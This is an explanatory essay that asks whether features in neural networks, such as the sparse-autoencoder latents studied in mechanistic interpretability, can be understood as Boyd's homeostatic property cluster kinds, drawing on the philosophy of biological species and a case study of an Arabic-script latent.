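# Homeostatic property cluster kinds as a model for neural network features

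## What is a feature in a neural network?

In an artificial neural network, a *feature* is whatever carries one piece of information and feeds it into later steps of the computation. The information might be that a text is in French, or that it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a network does from its internal workings, use features as their basic unit but have not agreed on a definition. Biologists have long had a similar problem defining species. The philosopher Richard Boyd responded by treating a species as a *homeostatic property cluster kind*, which is a group of properties that tend to occur together, along with the causal mechanisms that keep them together. Asking whether features are also kinds of this sort takes some background in machine learning.

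### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. The numbers computed for a given input are the network's *activations*. Training determines the network's *weights*, which then stay the same for every input. A list of $d$ activations is also a point in $d$-dimensional space, which is why much of the field's vocabulary is geometric.

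In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. Each layer includes a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number separately. Each output of this function is the activation of one *neuron*. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

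A neuron is thus a single axis of activation space. A *direction* is more general, since it can mix many neurons in fixed proportions. To measure how far an activation vector $h$ points along a direction $\phi$, researchers multiply the matching entries and add up the products, written $\phi^\top h$. Early evidence that directions carry meaning came from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words: taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generalised from results like this one. They call a representation linear if each feature $i$ has its own direction $W_i$ and the activations are a weighted sum of these directions,

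$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that input. Working out $x_i$ from the text may take many nonlinear steps. Only the last step, from the strengths to the activation vector, has to be linear.

Whether neurons deserve special attention depends on the part of the network. A word embedding has no preferred axes, because multiplying it by any invertible matrix $M$ and applying $M^{-1}$ to the next weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The residual stream is similar. An MLP does have preferred axes, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons there.

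### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Individual neurons often do not correspond to single features. In Inception v1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, and a researcher can infer little about the input from knowing that one of them is active.

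The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is that the features interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this trade-off in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the trained network stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

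In the pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a reading of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ on each neighbour and about $-0.81$ on each of the two far corners. ReLU removes the negative interference, but the positive interference remains as noise, which does little harm as long as the features rarely occur together.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off. Suppose four features, equally common and never present together, each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network gets that case right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss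 of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two of the four, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, researchers have to search for them. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the standard recipe. An encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for every entry $i$ in the dictionary:

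$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The vector $e_i$ and the number $b_i$ are learned, and ReLU sets the strength to zero whenever the match is poor. A decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions $d_i$ in those strengths, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these values to make the following loss small, on average over a great many tokens:

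$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rewritten ones. The second is a penalty on the total strength in use, which drives most of the $z_i$ to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Each strength is multiplied by the length of its direction because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking $z_i$ and lengthening $d_i$ to match. The penalty also lowers strengths that should be high, so later designs enforce sparsity in other ways. Top-$k$ autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest strengths on each input, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for every entry.

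Each entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*. Many papers call latents features, but a latent is better regarded as a candidate feature, because the loss doesn't measure what a direction means or how the model later uses it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. The training objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which doesn't establish that the dictionary has recovered structure that was really there. Dictionaries from separate training runs can differ, and a latent can be inactive even when the information is present, because a more specialised latent may have absorbed it.

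The method works on larger models, but imperfectly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens.

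### How latents get their labels

Latents have no labels after training. To label one, researchers run the model over a large body of text, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the latent, and look for what the top passages have in common. The top passages for one latent in the largest Claude dictionary referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so language models now propose labels and grade them. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well labels matched activating text, from 0 for a label irrelevant to the passage to 3 for one that cleanly identifies it.

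Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a label as a hypothesis about how the latent behaves, and they grade the support for it. Support is weak if the label rests only on hand-picked top passages, stronger if it predicts activation on unseen passages, and stronger still if it holds for near misses chosen to test it. Even high scores are not decisive. They cite a comparison by Heap and colleagues in which labelling scores were similar, in several settings, for trained networks and for networks with random weights.

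The passages that most strongly activate a latent also show only what triggers it, not how it affects the model's output. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on tokens related to cats but, when researchers intervene on it, raises the probability of words such as "cute" and "lovely".

### Competing definitions

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature in 2022 and were not fully satisfied with any of them. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. This includes too much, because "cat plus car" is a function of the input but looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". The second restricts features to properties that people can understand. This excludes too much, because AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, and that structure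 should count as a feature. The third defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This avoids both problems, but Elhage and colleagues concede that it is slightly circular, and it rests on a guess about networks larger than the one being studied. They worked with this definition but advised against settling on any definition too soon.

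Usage has not settled since. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for stricter causal standards in interpretability, list four things that researchers now call features:

- individual neurons;
- linear directions along which some property of interest varies;
- elements of an SAE's dictionary, the dominant use today;
- components of a circuit, meaning the parts of a network that researchers have implicated in a particular behaviour.

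Their own definition is purely geometric. A feature is any subspace of the activations (or of a transformed version of them), and experiments are needed to determine whether a given subspace means anything. This is tidy, but because every subspace qualifies, we learn almost nothing about a subspace by calling it a feature. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure, straight or curved, whose activation is "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. This definition has the advantage that a structure can fail to meet it. But it requires a feature both to detect something and to have a matching effect. The cat example shows that one of these properties can occur without the other, and the definition doesn't explain why they should occur together.

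### Vehicle and content

Part of the disagreement is over the word "feature", which sometimes means an item inside the network and sometimes a property of the input. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate these meanings using the philosophy of mind's distinction between vehicle and content. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal item whose function is to carry information, such as a neuron or a direction. The *content* is the external condition that the vehicle stands for, such as a curve, a bridge or positive sentiment. For a map, the vehicle is the printed lines and the content is the territory.

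Williams had made the point in an earlier post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, with examples from the field's best-known papers. An influential 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues describes features as "connected by weights", which can be true only of vehicles, but also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* mostly uses the content sense but in places calls features directions or neurons. The distinction resolves some of the conflict between definitions. The three candidates from 2022 all describe contents, although the last identifies them by the neurons a network would dedicate to them, and the four uses Joshi and colleagues list all refer to vehicles. From here on, this report uses *feature* in the vehicle sense.

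The distinction separates two research questions: what a model represents, and which parts of it do the representing. It also raises the question of what makes a given vehicle stand for cats rather than for dogs or cat-shaped things, which philosophers have argued over for decades. Williams and colleagues list several possible answers, including the inputs that activate the vehicle, the outputs it helps to produce, the training examples and its relations to other vehicles. The first two answers assign different contents to the latent that links cats to "cute".

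They are also sceptical that a network has one true division into parts. Larger dictionaries tend to split a broad latent into narrower ones, and there is no agreed way to decide which level of detail is correct. Bricken and colleagues had already asked whether models are in some basic sense made of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They took no side, but thought that finding similar features in different models was evidence for the first view.

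### What an active feature is supposed to tell us

These questions matter more because researchers act on features as well as catalogue them. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good decomposition would let them monitor a network for a chosen feature, change the network's behaviour predictably by turning the feature up or down, and show that the network used a particular property of the data to produce its output. In each case, researchers start with one fact about a feature and expect others to follow. Templeton and colleagues made two of these expectations explicit for the latents they studied closely. They expected the concept in a latent's label to be reliably present in the text when the latent is active, and they expected changing the latent's activation to change the model's behaviour in a way that fits the label.

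What activates a latent and how it affects the model's output require separate evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang (2026) removed the same active latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed each time. Few latents had effects in a consistent direction across contexts. Some with clear descriptions of what activates them had weak or unexpected effects on the output.

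People make inferences of the same form with everyday and scientific categories. A zoologist who identifies an animal as a tiger expects it to eat meat and bear live young, without having watched this animal do either. Philosophers call such a category *projectible*, meaning that we can reliably expect what we find in some of its members to hold for others. The category "striped thing" is just as easy to apply but supports hardly any such expectations. A theory of kinds is meant to explain this difference, and also when an expectation that has held for some members is likely to fail for the next.

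## What is a homeostatic property cluster kind?

A *natural kind* is a grouping that reflects how the world is organised rather than people's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives samples of zinc as an example, and contrasts them with an arbitrary collection of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar. "Culinary vegetable" falls between the two, because it isn't arbitrary but reflects the interests of cooks. "Tiger" seems closer to zinc than to vegetables because it is projectible, meaning that what we learn about some tigers supports inferences about others. Philosophers have traditionally explained categories by essences or by conventions, and biological species are a problem for both explanations.

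### Essences and conventions

*Essentialism* is the view that each natural kind has an essence, meaning a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership. All members have it, and nothing else does. Traditional essentialists add that the essence lies inside the members, never changes, and explains their typical behaviour. Water is the standard example. All water is H₂O, nothing else is, and its molecular structure explains why it freezes and boils as it does. Chemical elements also have sharp boundaries. An atom with 17 protons is chlorine, an atom with 18 is argon, and no atom can have a number in between.

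*Conventionalism* is the view that people draw the boundaries between kinds. A weak conventionalist thinks that our categories probably miss whatever divisions nature has, because science is not equipped to find them. A strong conventionalist thinks that there are no such divisions, and therefore that a botanist's classification of plants matches nature no better than a cook's.

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke held something like the weak view. He thought that the arrangement of particles too small to observe determines how a substance behaves, but that people can sort substances only by their observable qualities. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, explains why this was a problem for Locke. Suppose that every sample of a substance tested so far dissolves in acid because of its microscopic structure. We can expect the next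 sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think its structure is similar. If people drew the boundary of the category without regard to structure, we have no such reason, and even a guess would be groundless. The name "jade", for example, covers two different minerals, so a test on one piece may tell us little about another.

Chemists have general knowledge of substances, so at least some of their categories must follow divisions that they didn't invent. Locke saw part of this difficulty and suggested that naturalists define each kind by the qualities they always find together in its members, which already makes the kind's boundary depend partly on nature.

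### Why species fit neither view

A traditional essence of tigers would be an inner trait that every tiger has and no other animal has. Biologists have found no such trait. As *Species, Variability, and Integration* points out, members of one species vary a great deal, while members of different species may have similar bodies and genes. Stripes can't be the essence, because zebras have them and some white tigers have almost none.

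Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007) argue in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails* that the essentialist's search for a better candidate for a species' essence is misguided, because variation is part of what it is to be a species. A biologist who ignored the differences between tigers, as a physicist can ignore the differences between electrons, would overlook natural selection, which works on those differences and stops when they run out.

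Conventionalism has the opposite weakness. If the boundary of "tiger" were only a human decision, it would be a coincidence that zoologists' predictions about new tigers usually come true. Zoologists also decide which predictions matter to them, as a conventionalist could point out, but that decision doesn't determine whether the predictions come true.

The standard response among philosophers of biology, due to Michael Ghiselin and David Hull, is that a species is a single individual spread out over space and time, not a kind. Each tiger is a part of its species, much as a cell is part of a tiger. This accounts for variation, since the parts of an individual don't have to resemble each other. Wilson and colleagues reply that the parts of a real individual are joined together and depend on each other, whereas tigers in India and Sumatra live separate lives. The proposal also doesn't extend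 to the rest of biology. Ecologists generalise about predators, for example, but nobody thinks that all predators make up one individual.

### Properties that keep occurring together

Boyd's alternative borrows from an older theory of meaning, which says that some words have no strict definition and apply to anything that has enough of the properties on a list, with no single property required. Its proponents thought that our concepts determine what is on the list. In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) kept the list but argued that causes in the world hold its properties together, so investigators have to discover which properties belong on it. His main purpose was to show that "good" could refer to a real property without having an exact definition, but he described biological species as the paradigm cases. He called such kinds *homeostatic property cluster* (HPC) kinds and described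 them in eleven conditions. His 1999 paper on species revised these conditions and added one about change over time.

The first condition is a *property family*, a set of properties that occur together in an important number of cases. For tigers, this includes stripes, a large body, retractable claws, a diet of meat and live birth. The clustering has to be contingent, meaning that logic alone doesn't guarantee it. An animal can have a tiger's stripes without its diet, as zebras do. The three sides and three angles of a triangle don't cluster contingently, because geometry guarantees that they occur together.

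The second condition rules out clusters that are statistical accidents. In a small survey of animals, the striped ones might happen to be the oldest, but we would have no reason to expect the same in the next survey. In an HPC kind, something makes the properties keep occurring together, which Boyd compares to homeostasis.

In physiology, homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions suitable for life. In the textbook version, the body acts like a thermostat, detecting when its temperature has moved away from a set value and correcting it. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* attributes this narrow version to the cyberneticists and contrasts it with the work of Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon, who founded the subject and were more broadly interested in how organisms maintain themselves. Boyd says that the term is sometimes literal and sometimes a metaphor, so an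 HPC kind doesn't need a feedback loop. The term is literal for a single tiger, whose body actively keeps its typical properties in place for years, but a metaphor for the species, which has no set value and nothing that measures departures from it.

A homeostatic property cluster kind needs one or both of two causal arrangements. The properties may support each other directly, so that an animal with some of them is more likely to have the rest, or a separate process may maintain them all. Wilson and colleagues illustrate mutual support with two properties that members of a species usually have: the ability to interbreed and a similar set of genes. When tigers from different areas mate, useful new genes spread through the population, and incoming genes that work badly with the common ones tend to die out. Interbreeding therefore keeps tigers genetically similar. Genes also affect the ability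 to interbreed, because they influence mating behaviour and help determine whether the young will survive and be fertile.

Other causes act on tigers from outside this loop. All tigers descend from the same founding population. They live in broadly similar ways, so they face similar pressures from natural selection. Their embryos can also develop only within certain limits. Wilson and colleagues think the relative importance of these causes may differ between species, and that only research can determine it.

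They also distinguish the *surface* properties that we use to recognise a species from the *basic* properties that explain why the surface ones cluster. A tiger's stripes are a surface property, while ancestry and interbreeding are basic ones. Basic properties are often relations to other animals, so we couldn't find them by examining one tiger. This is another departure from traditional essentialism, which looks for the explanation inside each member.

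Ian Hacking objected that people, not nature, group things that share only a family resemblance. In his 1991 paper, Boyd left open whether some clusters are like this, but denied that all of them are. Tigers would interbreed and pass on their genes even if nobody had ever grouped them under a name. Boyd's answer relies heavily on the idea of mechanisms, and critics such as Carl Craver have questioned whether nature alone determines where a mechanism begins and ends. Other philosophers have proposed versions of the account without mechanisms.

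The third condition is that the clustering has important effects, which the properties produce jointly, together with some or all of the mechanisms that sustain them. A tiger's strength, claws, teeth and camouflage together allow it to kill large deer, and so affect how many deer live in a forest. A striped coat alone would not have this effect. Summaries of Boyd's account often mention only clustering and homeostasis, but *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters* observes in a footnote that he probably meant some of the other nine conditions to be necessary as well. Without the third condition, a cluster could qualify even if its members shared nothing worth knowing.

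### Incomplete members and blurred boundaries

Two of Boyd's conditions concern the name of the kind. People apply a term such as "tiger" to things in which most of the property family occurs together. The term's definition consists of properties and the mechanisms that sustain them. We can't work out which ones belong in it just by thinking about the term's meaning, and finding out can be a difficult scientific problem. Some biologists, for example, include the exchange of genes between populations in their definition of a species, because they think this exchange holds the other properties together. On Boyd's view, a word gets its reference from causal connections between things and how people use the word, so two communities could define "tiger" differently, or even wrongly, and still refer to the same animals.

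Because the kind is defined by a cluster, a thing can belong to it with only some of the properties, or with only some of the mechanisms at work. Boyd calls this *imperfect homeostasis*. A white tiger is still a tiger although it lacks the usual colouring, and so is a zoo-raised tiger that never hunts. So is an infertile tiger, which has the usual ancestry but passes on no genes.

This flexibility raises a worry about what keeps other things out of a kind. Wilson and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary kind whose property family has ten members, *a* to *j*. One individual has *a, c, e* and *g*, and another has *b, d, f* and *h*. They share none of these properties, yet the account allows both to belong to the kind. A third individual has *g, h, i* and *j*. It shares one property with each of the others but might still not belong, so counting properties can't decide such cases.

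They answer by asking how the properties depend on each other and on the mechanisms, and how much of this causal organisation survives when particular properties are missing. A tiger without stripes has nearly everything else that tigers have. But if a whole population could no longer breed with other tigers, it would lose the exchange of genes that keeps tigers alike, and many of its other traits could diverge over time. Boyd likewise treats the weight of each property as a question for scientific theory. He adds that the answer may depend on particular facts about how the mechanisms operate, so the same incomplete set of properties could be enough for membership in one setting but not in another. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that we often can't use the account to classify an unusual case until somebody understands the mechanisms.

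Whether something belongs to a kind is sometimes indeterminate. Tigers and lions descend from a common ancestral population that split gradually, and some populations were intermediate while the two lineages were separating. Boyd thinks there may be no answer to whether the animals in those populations were already tigers, even given all the relevant facts and true theories, because the causes that make tigers a kind were only partly in place.

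We could remove the uncertainty by choosing a date and counting every animal in the lineage born after it as a tiger. Boyd claims that a significantly sharper boundary of this sort would make the category less useful. An animal born the day before the chosen date would be almost identical to one born the day after, so the rule would draw a distinction that explains nothing. It would also hide the gradual change by which new species form, which is one of the main things evolutionary biologists want to explain.

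He supports the claim with a thought experiment about health, which he considers an almost perfect example of a homeostatic cluster. Suppose researchers comparing medical treatments have to decide which of two patients is healthier, and medical theory doesn't settle the question. They would try to choose a rule that didn't favour any treatment over another. But we want natural kinds to influence our conclusions, by leading us to generalisations that will hold up. Choosing a rule for its neutrality is therefore a sign that the researchers are making a practical decision, not identifying a natural distinction.

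In Boyd's view, precision about borderline cases comes from describing exactly how each case resembles typical members of the kind and how it differs. The claim about sharper boundaries can also be tested for each proposed kind. For example, "tiger" would fail the condition if zoologists found a much more precise category that supported the same predictions and explanations.

The condition Boyd added in 1999 allows the cluster itself to change. Tigers in the Russian Far East are larger than those in Sumatra, and the tigers of the distant future may differ from both, but these differences don't by themselves make them different kinds. Boyd identifies the cluster as we identify a historical object or process, which can remain the same thing while its characteristics change. If the kind were a fixed list of properties, any change to the list would replace one kind with another. Gold can't vary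 in this way, since an atom that gains or loses a proton is no longer gold. *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* (2005) argues that Boyd's account still fails to capture the historical nature of species, and that its focus on similarity cannot explain stable differences within them.

### What makes a kind natural

A cluster of properties and a mechanism explain how a kind holds together, but not why it counts as natural. Boyd explains this with the *accommodation thesis*. Categories support reliable predictions and explanations only if they fit the causal structure of the world, so a successful science has to adjust, or accommodate, its categories to that structure. A kind is natural to the extent that it contributes to this fit.

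The thesis makes naturalness a matter of degree. Boyd's 1991 examples are genes, fish forks and marriage. Biologists use "gene" to predict and explain, so its definition has to fit the facts about heredity. The definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary, because hardly anyone draws scientific conclusions from the category. "Legally married in New York State" falls in between because it depends both on consent, which helps explain how people behave, and on rules about who counts as properly ordained clergy, which lawmakers could easily have written differently.

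The fit also depends on the kind of inquiry. "Tiger" is a good category for someone studying anatomy or reproduction. An ecologist who wants to know why deer numbers are falling may do better with "predator", which groups tigers with wolves and implies little about anatomy. Neither category has to be the single correct way to sort animals. John Dupré defends a similar position, *promiscuous realism*, according to which the world has many real divisions that cut across each other.

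Human interests help to decide which kinds count, but only because people choose which questions they want a category to help answer. Whether it does help depends on the world, and investigators can be wrong about that, so this is not a return to conventionalism. For example, chemists once regarded "phlogisticated air" as a genuine kind of gas, but abandoned the category after Antoine Lavoisier's reform of chemistry in the eighteenth century.

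### Natural kinds that are not clusters

Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that Boyd claimed neither that all natural kinds are HPC kinds nor that all HPC kinds are natural kinds, and that both claims are false. Many philosophers have read Boyd as making both claims, partly because he presented the account in pieces over about twenty-five years, usually while arguing for something else.

Electrons are the clearest counterexample to the first claim. They all have exactly the same mass, and as far as physicists know, no underlying process keeps it at that value; it is a basic number in the theory. So electrons are not a homeostatic cluster, but it would be absurd to deny that they are a natural kind. Magnus argues against the second claim using Dominic Murphy's worry about chartered accountants, who share properties because they all passed the same exams. Someone who accepts accountants as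 a natural kind could still think of a more trivial cluster with a cause behind it, and if all such clusters counted, the idea of a natural kind would no longer be useful.

Magnus solves this by separating two questions. The *taxonomy question* is what distinguishes natural kinds from arbitrary categories. The *ontology question* is what in the world makes a particular category meet that standard. Boyd answers the taxonomy question with the accommodation thesis. He answers the ontology question by saying that many natural kinds, though not all, are homeostatic clusters; he describes such clusters only as "a class of natural kinds".

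Whether a neural network feature is a natural kind and whether it is an HPC kind are separate questions, so evidence on one doesn't settle the other. A feature might support reliable predictions because it has an exact definition, as a chemical element does, which would make it a natural kind but not an HPC kind. Researchers might also find a cluster of properties in a network, and a cause that sustains it, but learn nothing useful by grouping things that way.

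Magnus also divides HPC kinds by their history. In a *token-HPC*, all the members belong to one causal history, as the members of a species do. If an animal on another planet had evolved independently to look and behave exactly like a tiger, it would not be a tiger. The members of a *type-HPC* can have separate causes, as long as the causes are of the same sort. Water may be an example, since the interactions between hydrogen and oxygen that give it its properties would be the same on that planet as on Earth, even without a shared history.

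## What would it mean for a feature to be such a kind?

A species has many members, but each direction in a trained network exists only once, so it isn't obvious what the members of a feature kind could be. The feature's activity does recur, at some token positions in a text and not at others. Each position on which the network runs is an *occasion*. On the main reading followed here, the members of a feature kind are occasions within one trained model.

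The claim is that certain properties of these occasions tend to occur together: something in the text, activity along a particular direction, activity in certain other features, and a particular change in the output. The model's weights cause them to occur together, and they jointly affect what the model does. No single property has to be present every time. Strictly speaking, the kind is the class of occasions, and the feature is the item inside the network that is active on most of them.

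The claim that a feature is a homeostatic property cluster kind is about individual features, such as a feature for Arabic script. Whether "feature" in general is a kind, with the Arabic-script feature as one of its members, is a separate question.

### Occasions or matching units

*Unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* describes an earlier experiment in sorting occasions. A researcher collected a network's activations for many input words and grouped them by similarity. Nobody had given the network categories for these words, but nouns and verbs formed separate groups. The verbs divided further by whether they take a direct object, and the nouns by whether they name something animate.

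On a second reading, the members are matching units in different models. The Arabic-script latent in one network and its counterpart in another would both be members. Elhage and colleagues wrote of a similar idea, "the same features forming reliably across models", and Anthropic later described learned features as "largely universal". This reading would explain why a discovery about one model often holds for the next. The sustaining cause would be whatever separate training runs have in common, such as their data and architecture. The first reading explains only why we can observe a feature on some occasions and expect it to behave similarly on others in the same model.

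In Magnus's terms, the first reading gives a token-HPC, because all the occasions share one training history. The second gives something closer to a type-HPC, although two networks that learned from the same text also share some history.

The first reading fits what researchers usually do with features. Someone who monitors or steers a deployed model reasons from past occasions to new ones. The first reading is also easier to test, since researchers can inspect and change the weights of a single model. The second reading partly depends on the first, because we can't match units between models without some idea of what makes each one a unit.

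Units in different models could also match for several reasons. *An ontology of representations* argues that current AI systems are converging on the statistics of the human-scale world, as human instruments and theories filter it, rather than on objective kinds. If so, matching units could still form an HPC kind, but the shared source of their data would be a large part of the mechanism.

### Filling in Boyd's scheme

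Medicine offers a useful pattern for the rest of the mapping. de Canson (2026), in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, argues that the symptoms of a disease, its biological signature, its response to treatment and its prognosis tend to occur together because of its pathophysiology, the disturbance in the body that produces them. She counts this disturbance as a mechanism in Boyd's sense. A feature has corresponding parts:

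| | Species | Disease | Feature in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Individual tigers | Individual cases | Occasions |
| Property family | Stripes, diet, live birth | Symptoms, biological signature, response to treatment, prognosis | Trigger, companion features, output effect, direction |
| Sustaining mechanism | Ancestry, interbreeding, selection | Pathophysiology | Weights that compute the feature and weights that read it |

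The *trigger* is whatever in the input activates the feature. The *companions* are the other features that tend to be active with it. The *output effect* is the difference the feature makes to the model's predictions, which researchers can measure by removing or amplifying the feature. The *direction* is the pattern of activations that carries the information.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) uses two of these properties to define representation. A part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the model receives instances of the concept, and if removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction. He reviewed the evidence on individual units and found that they often respond only weakly to the concepts researchers assign to them and don't play the matching role in prediction. On his definition,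 such a unit does not represent the concept. The cluster account instead treats trigger and effect as properties that usually, but not always, occur together, and it requires a cause that explains why they usually do.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the whole mapping. It describes SAE features as intermediate steps in causal chains from a prompt's tokens to changes in next-token probabilities, and it holds that features get their meaning from these chains. Boyd's account would add an explanation of why a chain runs in much the same way each time.

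The explanation of why a feature's properties occur together starts with the weights. Earlier weights turn the trigger into activity along the feature's direction, and later weights turn this activity into an effect on the output. Within a single pass through the network, causes run only from input to output, so these properties can't support each other as interbreeding and genetic similarity do in tigers. Instead, the weights are a separate mechanism that maintains them all. When the model writes text, however, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, which creates a loop. For example, Arabic output gives an Arabic-script feature more Arabic to respond to.

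### The Arabic-script feature

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues measured most of these properties for one of the 4,096 latents in a dictionary for their small one-layer model. This latent responds to the script used for Arabic, Farsi and Urdu.

To test the trigger, they needed a way to recognise Arabic script without consulting the latent. Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. This allowed them to score each piece of text $s$ by how much likelier it is in Arabic script than in the data as a whole:

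$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent, about 620 times its overall share. It made up only 25% of the tokens that activated the latent most weakly, but 98% of those with an activation strength above 5.

The latent also didn't fire on some Arabic text. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", which means "the", but another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places. When the model's vocabulary split an Arabic character into two tokens, the main latent typically fired on the second and a third latent fired on the first. Even so, the main latent's activation correlated at 0.74 with the script score over 40 million tokens.

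For the output effect, Bricken and colleagues first looked at the weights. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and then converts these scores into probabilities. In a one-layer model, we can approximate a latent's direct effect on the logits by multiplying its direction $d$ by the weights that come after it:

$$w = d \, W_{\text{down}} \, \pi L \, W_{\text{unembed}}$$

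Here $W_{\text{down}}$ holds the output weights of the MLP, $W_{\text{unembed}}$ produces the logits, and $\pi$ and $L$ approximate a normalisation step between them. Most entries of $w$ were close to zero, but a small, separate group had high values and corresponded to Arabic characters and fragments of them.

These numbers measure what the latent could do, so the team also tested what it did on real text. They ran the model as far as the MLP, subtracted the latent's contribution throughout the passage, and let the computation continue. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens, and the only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks also used in other scripts. They then gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value. The model's continuations changed as the team would expect if the latent stood for Arabic script.

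The output tests are the most valuable evidence for the cluster account. The autoencoder was trained without regard to effects on the output, so it could have found a pattern in the text that the model never used. The match between what triggers a feature and how it affects the output was therefore an empirical finding.

The direction had coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest were negative. No single neuron corresponded to it. The neuron whose activity followed the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

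The second reading of membership also had some support. Bricken and colleagues trained another transformer on the same data from different random starting weights, and looked for the latent whose activity best matched that of the original latent. The correlation was 0.91, and the new latent also raised the logits of Arabic tokens. The two latents' logit weights agreed less well on other tokens, which the team attributed to interference from superposition.

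Bricken and colleagues say that they chose cases that were easy to analyse. A script has a clear definition, whereas it would be hard to write a simple test for text about fantasy games. Their cases also differed in that the dictionary contained several latents for Arabic script but only one for DNA sequences.

Later work makes a single latent look less like a complete feature. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, labels one latent in the much larger Llama-3.1-8B "various forms of the Arabic script". Like other automatic labels, this is evidence only about what triggers the latent. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) re-examined Anthropic's claims about extracting features and named their paper after a coffee feature that activates on coffins.

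Larger models also reuse some directions across languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two models with about 8 billion parameters each and found that the models often represent grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense with the same directions in many languages. Removing only the multilingual latents reduced a classifier's performance to near chance across languages. So a feature for one script may account for only a small part of how such a model handles Arabic.

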